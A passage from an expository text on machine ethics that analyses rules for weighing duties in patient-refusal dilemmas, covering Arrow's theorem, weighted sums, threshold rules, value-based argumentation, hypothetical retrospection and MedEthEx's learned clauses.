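Accepting ranks above reminding under two of the three duties, non-maleficence and autonomy. Reminding ranks above notifying under beneficence and autonomy, and notifying ranks above accepting under non-maleficence and beneficence. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each duty's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern among human voters in 1785.

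If a program compares two actions in the circle and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the patient's care would depend on the order of the comparisons. If the program starts with accepting and reminding, it ends up notifying the nurse. If it starts with reminding and notifying, it ends up accepting the refusal. MedEthEx's procedure requires one action to beat all the others. None does here, so the procedure would leave the decision to a person.

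People may have the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), experimenters had found that a person's preferences between pairs of options often form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May explained these cycles as the result of a kind of majority vote among the person's criteria. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) extends the idea to all the influences on a person's behaviour, so that someone either follows one influence fanatically or acts on some compromise between them.

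### Arrow's theorem

Better voting methods do not solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that covers every method of combining rankings. Put in terms of duties, it concerns rules that receive each duty's ranking of the actions and return an overall ranking. It sets five conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
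- If every duty ranks a above b, so does the overall ranking.
- No single duty prevails every time it favours one action over another.
- The overall order of a and b depends only on how each duty orders a and b.

If there are more than two actions, no rule meets all five conditions. The fifth condition resembles the requirement about irrelevant actions, but it covers cases where the rankings change while the available actions stay the same.

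Majority voting among three duties satisfies all the requirements when there are only two actions. A single comparison can't produce a cycle, and there is no third action to affect the result. Any two duties can also outvote the third, so no duty always decides. The theorem therefore poses no problem for MedEthEx as long as it chooses only between accepting a patient's decision and trying again to change it.

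With a third action, as in the blood-thinner case, any overall ranking without ties must go against at least one of the three majorities. Suppose it puts accepting above notifying, which only autonomy favours. By the last condition, the rule must do so whenever autonomy alone favours accepting over notifying. Now take another patient for whom this is true and every duty ranks notifying above reminding. The overall ranking must put accepting above notifying and notifying above reminding, so it must also put accepting above reminding, even if both other duties favour reminding over accepting. Autonomy alone now determines a second comparison. Repeating this step for the remaining pairs shows that autonomy determines every comparison, which the fourth condition forbids. If the ranking goes against a different majority, the same argument shows that a different duty determines every comparison.

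A fixed order of duties meets the other four conditions but breaks this one, because the first duty always prevails. Relaxing the demand for a full ranking, so that strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the remaining rules give each duty in some group a veto. If all three duties had a veto, the rule would leave the actions tied in all four refusal cases.

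The philosopher Susan Hurley questioned whether the theorem applies to duties. She argued that voters could have any preferences, whereas a moral value can rank a given set of actions in only one way, so a rule for weighing values does not have to handle every combination of rankings. Her argument is convincing for one person facing one decision. But a machine applies the same rule to many patients, and a duty's ranking can change from one patient to the next. Non-maleficence, for example, ranks reminding a patient differently when there is a risk of a double dose.

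Hurley's point does suggest a partial solution, which is to use the rule only where the rankings follow a suitable pattern. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies this approach to benchmarks that combine several criteria. In the blood-thinner case, suppose the robot can see that tonight's tablet is still in the box. Reminding is then safer than accepting, so non-maleficence ranks notifying first, reminding second and accepting last. The three actions now lie on a line from least to most intrusive, and each duty ranks one action highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of duties, majority voting on such rankings never produces a circle, and here it chooses reminding. But the designer cannot guarantee that the rankings will follow this pattern for every patient, because the tablet may not be in the box.

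### Comparable scores

A more general solution is to give the rule more information. Arrow's rules receive only rankings, so they cannot distinguish a slight advantage from an overwhelming one. Scores contain that information, but the economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each voter's preferences is not enough unless those strengths can be compared between voters. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) gives two kinds of comparison that help: whether one person is worse off than another, and whether one person gains more from a change than another does. For duties, the equivalents are whether an action violates autonomy more seriously than it violates beneficence, and whether switching actions gains more for one duty than it loses for another.

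If the scores in the blood-thinner case are comparable, a rule can add them up. Notifying gets +1, reminding 0 and accepting −1, so the robot notifies the nurse. But suppose one point of autonomy is worth three points of either other duty. Accepting then gets +1, reminding 0 and notifying −3, so the robot should accept the refusal. Each duty still ranks the actions as before, but the change in the duties' relative weight has reversed the decision.

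The −2 to +2 scale hides this assumption by using the same five numbers for every duty. The definitions of the scores don't establish that a −2 for autonomy is as bad as a −2 for non-maleficence. A rule that doesn't add scores can still need a rate of exchange between duties, for example if it treats one point of non-maleficence as outweighing two points of autonomy.

A weaker form of comparison needs no addition. The rule can treat the scores as grades, like "good" or "poor", and rank each action by its middle grade. In the blood-thinner case the middle grades are −1 for accepting, 0 for reminding and +1 for notifying, so the system again notifies the nurse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, adapted to grades, if everyone uses the grades in the same way. But it can still fail to choose a dominant action, because scores of 0, 0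 and +2 have the same middle grade as scores of 0, 0 and +1.

Philosophers have long disputed whether duties can be compared at all. *Ethics2vec* (2025) describes values as incommensurable when they cannot be evaluated on a common scale. Arrow doubted that feelings in different people's minds could be added up, but that seems harder than comparing two duties to one patient. A clinician who judges that a small benefit is not worth an argument has already made such a comparison. The difficulty is in making these comparisons consistently, and the physicians who tagged VALUEPRISM's cases often disagreed even about whether a principle was involved.

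### Checking the Andersons' four criteria

The Andersons ask that an ethical theory be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with expert intuition. A program can do almost all of the checking for consistency. With three duties and five possible scores for each, an action can have only 5³ = 125 sets of scores, which makes 15,625 ordered pairs, including each set paired with itself. A computer can apply the rule to every pair, look for sets that supersede themselves or each other, and then search for longer cycles. Even with Ross's seven duties there are only 78,125 sets of scores. The Andersons chose a logical form for their rules partly so that software could confirm consistency automatically.

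The same search can check completeness in a narrow sense, by finding any scores for which the rule returns nothing. But the Andersons use the word more broadly, to mean that a theory should give an answer for any dilemma a person might face. Searching the scores cannot reveal a duty or action that the designers left out, or a kind of patient they never imagined.

A designer can partly measure how practical a rule is by timing the program and counting the questions a clinician has to answer, but needs a trial on a ward to find out whether clinicians can answer them reliably during a night shift.

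No formal check can establish that a rule agrees with intuition, because that depends on what ethicists think. For example, a rule that adds up the scores, chooses the highest total and passes ties to someone else meets all seven requirements. Yet for the religious patient, it scores accepting his decision at −2 and trying again at +3, so it recommends arguing with him. The requirements remove rules that cannot be right under any view of ethics, but many wrong rules remain.

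### When to hand over

The demand for completeness conflicts with the Andersons' own view that machines should probably not act where ethicists disagree. If h counts as an answer, the conflict formally disappears, because a rule can hand over every case and still be complete, but such a rule is useless. A sensible extra requirement is that f(M, s) = h only if no action on the menu supersedes all the others.

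Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object to keeping machines out of disputed cases because declining to act is also a moral choice, gives up whatever good the machine would have done, and does nothing to encourage people to settle the dispute. The first reason is especially strong in medicine. Dyoub and colleagues describe a proposal for agents that suspend their operation and ask a human when their reasoning fails. If a reminder robot does this at bedtime and nobody answers, it has in effect chosen to let the patient miss a dose. Its designers therefore need to specify how long it waits and what it does in the meantime.

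Some evidence suggests that people value being able not to decide. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models released in 2024 and 2025 chose between two patients who needed the same kidney. When the options included flipping a coin, people used it in nearly every kind of case, while the models rarely did. Without the coin, people chose the less popular patient in about 17% of responses, compared with between 0.2% and 6% for the models, so the models' answers reflected little of the disagreement among people.

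Training smaller models on people's decisions made them express indecision more often, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. So a system that hands decisions to a person as often as people are undecided may still hand over the wrong ones. Most participants were not clinicians making real allocations, and a coin flip, unlike a handover, settles who gets the kidney. Still, the study gives a good reason to write the conditions for handing over into the rule, where someone can check them.

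A rule that made the machine hand over whenever a small scoring error could change the answer would be far too cautious in the refusal dilemma. Going by MedEthEx's answers, moving one duty by one step (say, from some harm to severe harm, or from a fully autonomous decision to one that is not) reverses the recommendation in 16 of the 18 possible cases, so the machine would hand over nearly every patient.

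A better condition for handing over depends on why the machine is in doubt. If the scores are uncertain, the machine can often ask another question or have a second clinician score the case. More information won't help if the scores are clear but ethicists disagree about what follows from them, so handing over is then reasonable. The clinician who takes over can talk to the patient, suggest an action that was not among the machine's options, and answer for the decision afterwards. However, the clinician may be no more likely to be right than the machine, and the patient's treatment may depend on who is on duty. When there is no time for more questions or a handover, the machine needs a default action, which the designers should choose with ethicists beforehand.

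## Rules written by hand: rankings, weights, thresholds and arguments

The most direct way to get a rule for choosing between actions is to write one by hand. A designer can rank the duties, weight them, set thresholds past which one duty yields to another, or list the arguments on each side and have a program work out which ones to accept. The four refusals are a quick test of each method. The calculations on them below use the scores published by Anderson and colleagues, but do not come from their work.

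As a reminder, these are the score differences (accepting minus trying again) for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy:

- antibiotic: −4, −4, +3 (the professional should accept)
- minor remedy: 0, −2, +2 (accept)
- chemotherapy: −2, −2, +2 (try again)
- facial surgery: 0, −4, +2 (try again)

### Strict ranking

Under a strict ranking, the system compares two actions on the most important duty and moves to the next duty only if they tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Three duties can be ranked in six orders, but some of these orders always give the same answers here.

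| Order of duties | Antibiotic | Minor remedy | Chemotherapy | Facial surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy first | Accept | Accept | Accept (wrong) | Accept (wrong) |
| Beneficence first | Try again (wrong) | Try again (wrong) | Try again | Try again |
| Non-maleficence, then beneficence | Try again (wrong) | Try again (wrong) | Try again | Try again |
| Non-maleficence, then autonomy | Try again (wrong) | Accept | Try again | Accept (wrong) |

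Every order of the duties gets exactly two of the four cases right, the same as the average from random guessing. Putting non-maleficence first leaves the minor remedy and the facial surgery for the next duty to settle. These two cases need opposite answers, but either of the remaining duties gives the same answer to both, so it gets one of them wrong.

A less strict version groups duties into layers. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes a system in which a higher layer always takes priority over a lower one, but the program adds the scores within each layer, with or without weights. A designer could put non-maleficence and autonomy in the top layer and beneficence below. For the antibiotic, the top layer's total is then −4 + 3 = −1, so the system would wrongly recommend trying again. Other arrangements fail too, for a reason that also rules out weighted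 sums.

Strict ranking is still useful for limits that should hold whatever else is at stake, such as Utah's ban on renewing prescriptions for controlled substances. It is also very easy to explain, since a single duty settles each choice, and it doesn't require anyone to compare a point of autonomy with a point of harm.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score difference by a weight for its duty and adds the results. If the total is positive the professional accepts the refusal, and if it is negative the professional tries again. With weights n for non-maleficence, b for beneficence and a for autonomy, the four cases set four conditions:

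- antibiotic: −4n − 4b + 3a > 0, so a > 4/3 × (n + b)
- minor remedy: −2b + 2a > 0, so a > b
- chemotherapy: −2n − 2b + 2a < 0, so a < n + b
- facial surgery: −4b + 2a < 0, so a < 2b

No set of non-negative weights gives the right answer in both the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases. Autonomy's weight, a, would have to be more than four thirds of the sum of the other two duties' weights, n and b, but also less than that sum. If n and b are both 1, for example, a must be above 2.67 and below 2. Allowing negative weights, which would reward harm, doesn't help, because the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases together require a to be negative, while the minor remedy and facial surgery cases together require it to be positive.

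The conflict is easier to see if the antibiotic's scores are halved to −2, −2 and +1.5. The chemotherapy's scores are −2, −2 and +2, so the only difference is a slightly higher autonomy score in favour of accepting the refusal. Any rule that adds up scores and recommends accepting the religious patient's refusal must therefore also recommend accepting the cancer patient's. The same is true of all three evaluation methods that Badea sets out, whatever the layers and however the designer weights the duties within them.

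A weighted sum can get at most three of the four cases right. Weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 give totals of −3.5, +1, −1 and −1, so its only mistake is to recommend arguing with the religious patient. This mistake is serious because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, the decision concerns the patient's own body.

MedEthEx's developers concluded in 2006 that linear weights could not capture how duties relate. No set of weights fits the four cases the program learned from, so Dyoub and colleagues can't be right when they describe it as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum.

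The problem is how the scale treats autonomy. A fully autonomous refusal has an autonomy difference of 3 and any other refusal has a difference of 2, so full autonomy counts for only 1.5 times as much. But in the Andersons' verdicts, full autonomy acts as a threshold. Once the patient's decision is fully autonomous, the size of the harm and the benefit no longer matters.

A designer could make the weighted sum work by widening the scale. Scores from −2 to +2 allow a difference of at most 4, and the difference for full autonomy would have to be larger. If it were 9, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would give the right answer in all four cases. But the 9 works only because nothing else on the scale is large enough to outweigh it, so it is in effect a threshold. If someone later added a fourth duty, the other duties together might outweigh full autonomy, and the program would not flag the change.

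### Thresholds

It is clearer to write the threshold openly:

1. If the refusal is fully autonomous, accept it.
2. Otherwise, try again if accepting would allow any preventable harm or a large loss of benefit.
3. Otherwise, accept it.

Line 1 applies when accepting scores +2 for autonomy. Line 2 applies when accepting scores −1 or −2 for non-maleficence, or −2 for beneficence. The antibiotic falls under line 1. The chemotherapy falls under line 2 because the patient would die sooner, and so does the facial surgery because the patient would lose so much. The minor remedy falls under line 3. The rule gives the right answer in all four cases, and MedEthEx learned the same rule from them.

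This is weaker evidence for the rule than it appears, because anyone who has seen four cases can write three lines that fit them. A better test is the other 14 possible cases, where some of the rule's answers are debatable. For example, the rule treats a small harm as a reason to try again but a small benefit as no reason. This fits Ross's view of the two duties, but a clinician who counted the virus's symptoms as "some harm" instead of a lost benefit would get the opposite recommendation for the same patient.

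The rule also doesn't account for earlier refusals. If the cancer patient keeps refusing for the same reason, his scores don't change, so the rule recommends trying again every time. A doctor would know when to stop, but the designers of a reminder robot would need to limit the number of attempts or add another action, such as calling a nurse.

Line 1 also requires a yes or no answer, but a clinician may be fairly sure, but not certain, that a patient's beliefs are his own and not his family's. The rule doesn't specify how sure the clinician must be, and a mistake in either direction is serious.

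### Arguments that promote values

Value-based argumentation starts from the objections to an answer, which thresholds do not show. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon extends a model by Phan Minh Dung that records only which arguments attack which others. Bench-Capon adds the value that each argument promotes and a ranking of the values. Argument X then defeats argument Y if X attacks Y and Y's value does not rank above X's.

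A program first accepts every argument that nothing defeats, then discards every argument that the accepted ones defeat, and repeats both steps with the rest. For a given ranking, this produces exactly one set of accepted arguments, provided no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value.

Bench-Capon's main example is a story from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, who has diabetes, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before falling into a coma, he hurries to the house of Carla, who also has diabetes. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The dispute is over whether he was justified and whether he owes her anything. It involves six arguments and two values, life and property.

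| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A person may use someone else's property to save their own life | Life | D, F |
| B | Hal may take the insulin only if he makes good the loss | Property | A, E |
| C | Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | Life | B |
| D | Poverty does not excuse theft | Property | C |
| E | Taking the insulin endangers Carla's life | Life | A |
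| F | Nobody may save their own life by endangering another's | Life | C |

Suppose life ranks above property. B attacks E but cannot defeat it, because B promotes only property. E is therefore accepted and defeats A. With A rejected, nothing defeats D or F. F defeats C, and with C rejected, nothing defeats B. The accepted arguments are B, D, E and F.

If property ranks above life, C can no longer defeat B, so B is accepted and defeats both A and E. D and F are still accepted, and C is rejected.

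Argument B survives under both rankings, so people who disagree about whether life or property matters more should still agree that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it before Carla needs it. The method's most attractive feature is that it can show when a dispute about values makes no difference to the case. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat each ranking as belonging to an audience. In a hospital, the patient, the family and the clinical team could be three audiences, and they could act on an argument that survives under all three rankings without first settling their differences.

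The agreement can be fragile, however. If Carla is a pharmacist who does not have diabetes, argument E no longer applies. Ranking life first then leaves A and C, so Hal owes her nothing, while ranking property first leaves B, D and F. Bench-Capon then adds an argument that other people with diabetes may depend on her stock, a reply that she has plenty, and a rejoinder that Hal can't know this. With these additions, B again survives under either ranking.

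Marek Sergot of Imperial College London objected in 2016 that this representation of the insulin case does not work well and does not scale. Dyoub and colleagues report his objection without his reasoning, but the example suggests some reasons. Removing one argument changed which others stood, so nobody can judge an argument without checking the whole network. The number of possible attacks to check also grows quickly, from 30 among six arguments to 380 among 20. Sergot proposed prioritised defeasible commands instead, such as "do not take what belongs to someone else, unless your life depends on it".

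Dennis and Perea del Olmo (2021), in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, also favour a logic of rules with exceptions. They especially value the way it separates rules from exceptions, but found that it needed more work to handle sequences of actions.

Sergot's complaint also seems fair when we apply the method to the refusals. For the religious patient, "accept, because it is his decision" and "try again, because he will probably die" attack each other. If these are the only arguments, the ranking of values decides between them, and the method gives the same wrong answers as a strict ranking. Adding facts improves it, because Bench-Capon lets a factual argument defeat any other. In the chemotherapy case, "he is ignoring clear evidence that he has cancer" defeats the argument from autonomy, but no comparable fact defeats it for the religious patient. Autonomy can therefore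 rank first without always prevailing. But the threshold rule gets the same results in three lines, whereas this method needs someone to supply each fact and each attack. For the minor remedy, it also needs an argument that so small a benefit isn't worth a dispute.

### Defending a choice after the fact

Badea tried the layered system on Hal too. Taking the insulin scores +1 for Hal's life, −1 for Carla's life and −1 for property, and leaving it scores the opposite. A selfish Hal, who ranks his own life first, takes it. An egalitarian Hal puts the two lives in the same layer, where they cancel out, so the choice depends on property and he leaves the insulin alone. This result is hard to accept because Hal will very probably die without insulin, while Carla faces only a risk, and the scores don't reflect that difference.

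The usual remedy is expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability, as the Jeremy program did. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues object that this requires a single number for every outcome. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Pereira and colleagues give the example of scoring an injury at −10 and a death at −100, which makes ten injuries as bad as one death.

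Strict duties are also hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. If any chance of breaking a duty made an action wrong, a doctor who must never harm a patient could hardly prescribe anything. A designer can instead forbid only those actions whose chance of breaking the duty exceeds some limit, but then has to choose the limit. Kolker and colleagues point out that allowing more risk when the benefit is greater could turn the duty into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

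Both papers use hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision-maker imagines each possible outcome, looks back from it, and asks whether the choice was defensible given what was known at the time. In Hansson's example, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. Tossing the coin is defensible even if they lose, because the chance of the holiday was worth much more than an apple, while someone who took the apple has no such defence for passing up that chance.

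To turn this into a program, Kolker and colleagues write an argument for every outcome of every choice, to the effect that the choice was acceptable even though it led there. An outcome of one choice attacks an outcome of another if two conditions hold:

- The attacked outcome breaks a principle that the attacking outcome does not.
- The choice behind the attacked outcome was, beforehand, the more likely of the two to break that principle.

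When the principle is well-being, the first condition becomes "turned out worse" and the second becomes "had the lower expected well-being". For each choice, the program adds up the probabilities of the attacked outcomes. This total is the choice's non-acceptability, and the program picks the choice with the lowest total.

The 2025 paper assigns probabilities to Hal's story. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so his chance of surviving the wait is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. He must either take the insulin at once or wait for the delivery. The table gives the results for two principles, the well-being of both people and an absolute ban on stealing.

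| Choice and outcome | Probability | Attack based on well-being | Attack based on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take: both live | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| Take: only Hal dies | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Take: only Carla dies | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Take: both die | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| Wait: Hal lives | 0.16 | No | No |
| Wait: Hal dies | 0.84 | Yes | No |

With each death valued at −10, the expected value is −5 for taking the insulin and −8.4 for waiting. If only well-being counts, the non-acceptability is 0 for taking the insulin and 0.84 for waiting, so Hal should take it. He could defend that choice even if both of them died, because it offered the better odds.

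If the ban on stealing counts as much as well-being, every outcome of taking the insulin is open to attack, and the non-acceptability of taking it rises to 1. Waiting stays at 0.84, so Hal should now wait, and will probably die. A designer can prevent this by ranking well-being above the ban. In the 2025 version, an attack fails if a higher-ranked principle favours the choice under attack, so the non-acceptability of taking the insulin returns to 0.

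The procedure does fairly well on refusals. Suppose that the infection kills 70% of patients who go without the antibiotic, that the drug always works, and that one more conversation would persuade half of those who refuse. The two principles are to prevent death and never to contest a fully autonomous refusal. For the religious patient, accepting the refusal has a non-acceptability of 0.7, because he may die, while trying again has a value of 1, because it is certain to contest his decision. For the panicking patient, the second principle does not apply, so the value for accepting is still 0.7 but the value for trying again is 0. The procedure therefore gives the right answer for both patients without ranking the principles. For the minor remedy, it gives the right answer only if bothering the patient with another argument counts against trying again.

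Non-acceptability adds up probabilities but ignores how bad the outcomes are, which is a serious weakness. If the infection were certain to kill the religious patient, both choices would have a non-acceptability of 1 and the procedure could not choose between them. The same problem appears in the main example of the 2023 paper. A student is revising the night before a test, and an automated library can recommend the right book only by misusing other students' borrowing records. Recommending the book is certain to break data protection law, so its non-acceptability is 1. Not recommending it leaves a 70% chance that the student fails, so its non-acceptability is 0.7. The library therefore makes no recommendation, and with the same probabilities it would make none even if the student's life depended on the book.

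### Plans with several steps

Most care involves a series of decisions, and a rule for single choices handles these badly, as the endless reminders show. The 2025 paper extends hypothetical retrospection to whole plans. It first discards any plan that another plan dominates, then applies hypothetical retrospection to the rest.

Kolker and colleagues tested this on a longer version of Hal's story, in which he must reach the house and search it, may be arrested, and can leave money behind. When the two lives ranked equally, the program's plan was to steal the insulin, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla's life ranked first, the plan was to stay at home. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raised the non-acceptability to 0.237 but did not change the plan, apparently because Hal would usually die before he could steal anything. Replacing the ban with a rule that allowed theft with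 compensation lowered it to 0.147, and Hal left the larger of two possible sums.

A plan can also continue a good action for too long. Kolker and colleagues imagine an investment system that gives to charity until its owner is bankrupt, and they prevent this by limiting what a plan may cost. A ward robot would need a similar limit so that it didn't spend the whole evening comforting one lonely patient.

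Each test took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. But the program compares every possible course of events under every remaining plan, and the team expects computation to grow exponentially, so they recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The probabilities are a bigger obstacle in medicine. Those in Hal's case are invented, and a clinician will rarely know the chance that one more conversation would change a patient's mind. The 2023 program also accepts verbal estimates such as "probable", which are more realistic but less exact.

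### Explaining and changing a rule

A patient or relative who challenges a decision needs a reason they can dispute. A threshold rule can give the condition that applied, such as "he was not thinking clearly, and he would have died sooner". The relative can then reply that he was thinking clearly. A weighted total of −1 is much harder to dispute. Hypothetical retrospection gives an explanation as a complaint and a reply, which Kolker and colleagues compare to a real conversation. Someone objects that the other choice would not have broken a certain principle, and the reply is that it was more likely to break a different one. With many possible outcomes, the explanation could become very long.

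Hospitals will also want to change their rules. Suppose an ethics committee decides that staff should stop contesting refusals when only a modest harm and a modest benefit are at stake. The designer can change "any preventable harm" to "severe preventable harm" in the threshold rule, which alters the answer in only two of the 18 possible cases, including the chemotherapy case. No weighted sum could make the same change, because the chemotherapy case lies halfway between a refusal that risks only severe harm and one that risks only a large loss of benefit. A sum that recommends contesting both of those refusals must also recommend contesting the chemotherapy refusal.

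Another advantage of all these kinds of written rules is that their builders can use formal verification to test whether the reasoning works as intended. *Engineering Moral Agents* (2016), the summary of a seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, describes this as a clear advantage. The threshold rule seems the best of these methods for the refusal dilemma, partly because a committee can check it without special tools. There are only 18 possible cases, so the committee's members can read every answer on a single page and mark the ones they reject.

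## Learning a rule from ethicists' verdicts

Someone has to devise a threshold rule before a committee can check it. The builders of MedEthEx gave a program cases that ethicists had already decided, and it searched for a rule that fitted their verdicts. This technique, inductive logic programming, builds logic programs from examples and background knowledge (Lavrac, Dzeroski and Numao, 1999, *Inductive Logic Programming for Relational Knowledge Discovery*). These programs are lists of if-then rules, called clauses, that people can read.

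### Four verdicts and their reverses

MedEthEx had to learn when one action supersedes another. Each training example consists of three score differences, the first action's scores minus the second's. In a positive example, the first action is the right one. Anderson and colleagues supplied four positive examples, one for each refusal case, relying on a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on the project's ethicist. They swapped the two actions in each case to get four negative examples, which the rule must not accept.

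| Case | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | −4, −4, +3 | +4, +4, −3 |
| Minor remedy | 0, −2, +2 | 0, +2, −2 |
| Chemotherapy | +2, +2, −2 | −2, −2, +2 |
| Facial surgery | 0, +4, −2 | 0, −4, +2 |

In the usual procedure, described in lecture slides by Dutra (2024), the program finds a clause that covers as many positive examples as possible and few or no negative ones, and repeats this until every positive example is covered. In MedEthEx, a clause sets a minimum for each of the three duty differences, and it covers an example if all three differences reach their minimums. The program lowers these minimums as far as it can without covering a negative example.

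For the minor remedy, the differences are 0 for non-maleficence, −2 for beneficence and +2 for autonomy, so a clause with exactly those bounds would cover it. Each bound can then be lowered until one more point would make the clause cover a negative example. The bound for autonomy can drop to −1, but at −2 the clause would cover the minor remedy's own negative example. The bound for beneficence can drop to −3, but at −4 the clause would cover the negative example from the facial surgery. The bound for non-maleficence can drop to −1, but at −2 the clause would cover the one from the chemotherapy.

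The program learned four clauses, each from a different case:

| Clause | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | ≥ −4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ +3 |
| Minor remedy | ≥ −1 | ≥ −3 | ≥ −1 |
| Chemotherapy | ≥ +1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −2 |
| Facial surgery | ≥ −4 | ≥ +3 | ≥ −2 |

One action supersedes another if any row holds in full. A bound of −4 has no effect, since no difference can be lower.

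The antibiotic clause favors any action that is at least three points better for autonomy, whatever the harm. In this dilemma, only accepting a fully autonomous refusal meets that condition. The chemotherapy clause favors an action that is better at preventing harm, as long as it is no more than two points worse for autonomy. The facial surgery clause favors an action that is at least three points better for beneficence, with the same limit on autonomy. The minor-remedy clause favors an action that is not much worse than the other on any duty, which is an odd reason to prefer it.

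For refusals, the four clauses amount to the three-line threshold rule. Anderson and colleagues took this as support for Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good.

### The 18 possible refusals

The counts here are not in the paper but come from applying its published clauses to every possible case. The rule recommends exactly one action for each of the 18 possible refusals. It recommends accepting 11 and trying again in the other seven. The 11 consist of all nine fully autonomous refusals and the two others in which no harm is at stake and the lost benefit is small or nil.

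Four training cases were enough to cover the other 14, which pleased Anderson and colleagues. But 12 of the 14 follow from the assumption, which hardly anyone would dispute, that an action that is right in one case is also right in any case where every duty favours it at least as strongly. Accepting the refusal is right for the religious patient, who stands to lose the most the scale allows, so it must be right for every other fully autonomous refusal.

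The program had to guess in only two cases. In both, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, and treatment would prevent harm (some in one case, severe in the other) without improving quality of life. The program recommends trying again to change the patient's mind in both cases. That seems right, at least where the harm is severe, but an ethicist could have settled the two cases in a few minutes. The team chose its four cases well, and that choice accounts for most of the program's success.

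### All 729 differences

Outside the refusal dilemma, the clauses are much less reliable. They return an answer for all 729 possible sets of differences between two actions, but in 151 of them each action supersedes the other. One of the 151 sets has a difference of zero on every duty, so by the clauses every action supersedes itself.

In 80 of the 151, the chemotherapy and facial surgery clauses conflict. This happens when one action is safer, the other is at least three points more beneficial, and they differ by no more than two points on autonomy. Choosing between a safer drug and a more effective one is a common medical decision, and the rule can recommend each drug over the other.

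The other 71 contradictions depend on the minor-remedy clause. Under this clause, an action can be preferable even when it is worse on every duty, by one point for non-maleficence, three for beneficence and one for autonomy. Anderson and colleagues called the area the clause covers somewhat speculative. They intended the program to treat the clause as correct until a new case showed otherwise, and then to narrow it.

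The contradictions come from widening the clauses. A more cautious program would infer only what follows from the four verdicts and the assumption about stronger cases. It would never prefer each of two actions to the other, but it would leave 247 of the 729 sets undecided. This program seems the better choice for a medical adviser that can pass undecided cases to its user.

The problem never arises in MedEthEx, because the 18 refusals involve only 36 of the 729 sets, counting both directions. It could arise if someone reused the clauses elsewhere.

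### A third action

Reusing them can be as simple as adding another possible action. Suppose the doctor of the cancer patient who denies his illness can also give him some information and return tomorrow. Assume this option scores 0 on every duty, since it neither follows nor contests his wishes and a day's delay changes little. Accepting still scores −1, −1, +1, and trying again still scores +1, +1, −1.

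| Comparison | Score differences | Does the rule prefer the first action? |
|---|---|---|
| Try again over accept | +2, +2, −2 | Yes |
| Accept over try again | −2, −2, +2 | No |
| Try again over return tomorrow | +1, +1, −1 | Yes |
| Return tomorrow over try again | −1, −1, +1 | Yes |
| Return tomorrow over accept | +1, +1, −1 | Yes |
| Accept over return tomorrow | −1, −1, +1 | Yes |

MedEthEx recommends the action that supersedes all the others, but now trying again and returning tomorrow each supersede every other action, including each other. A program that stops at the first such action will recommend whichever is listed first. Adding the same action to the minor remedy or the facial surgery case also results in two actions that supersede all the others.

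A programmer could patch this by ignoring any preference that holds in both directions. No action would then beat all the others, and the program would leave the decision to the doctor.

The patch fails for the religious patient. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2, +2, trying again scores +2, +2, −1, and returning tomorrow still scores 0 on every duty. The rule prefers accepting to trying again, trying again to returning tomorrow, and returning tomorrow to accepting. Each preference holds in one direction only, so none of them is ignored and the cycle remains.

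A better method of learning from the same four cases would not remove this circle. The differences between returning tomorrow and accepting are +2, +2 and −2, the same as in the chemotherapy verdict. The differences between trying again and returning tomorrow are +2, +2 and −1, which make an even stronger case for trying again. So any rule must produce the same circle if it uses only differences, agrees with the four verdicts, and decides a stronger case the same way as a weaker one.

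This happens because different pairs of scores can give the same difference. Going from +2 to 0 for autonomy means no longer following a fully autonomous decision, and going from +1 to −1 means contesting one that was never fully autonomous, but both count as a loss of two points. A written threshold avoids this problem because its first line depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, not on how far apart the two actions' scores are.

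### EthEl's medication reminders

The Andersons next used a learned principle in a machine that acts, their medication-reminder system EthEl, which they presented in *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008). In 2010 they reported in *Scientific American* that they had built a first demonstration of a robot that used an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient.

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, discuss one of the Andersons' reminder cases. A dose taken on time would make the patient a little more comfortable, but the patient doesn't want it. Notifying the overseer scores 0 for non-maleficence, +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy, and not notifying scores 0, −1 and +2. The Andersons say the system shouldn't notify the overseer, and MedEthEx's clauses give the same answer because not notifying scores four points higher for autonomy.

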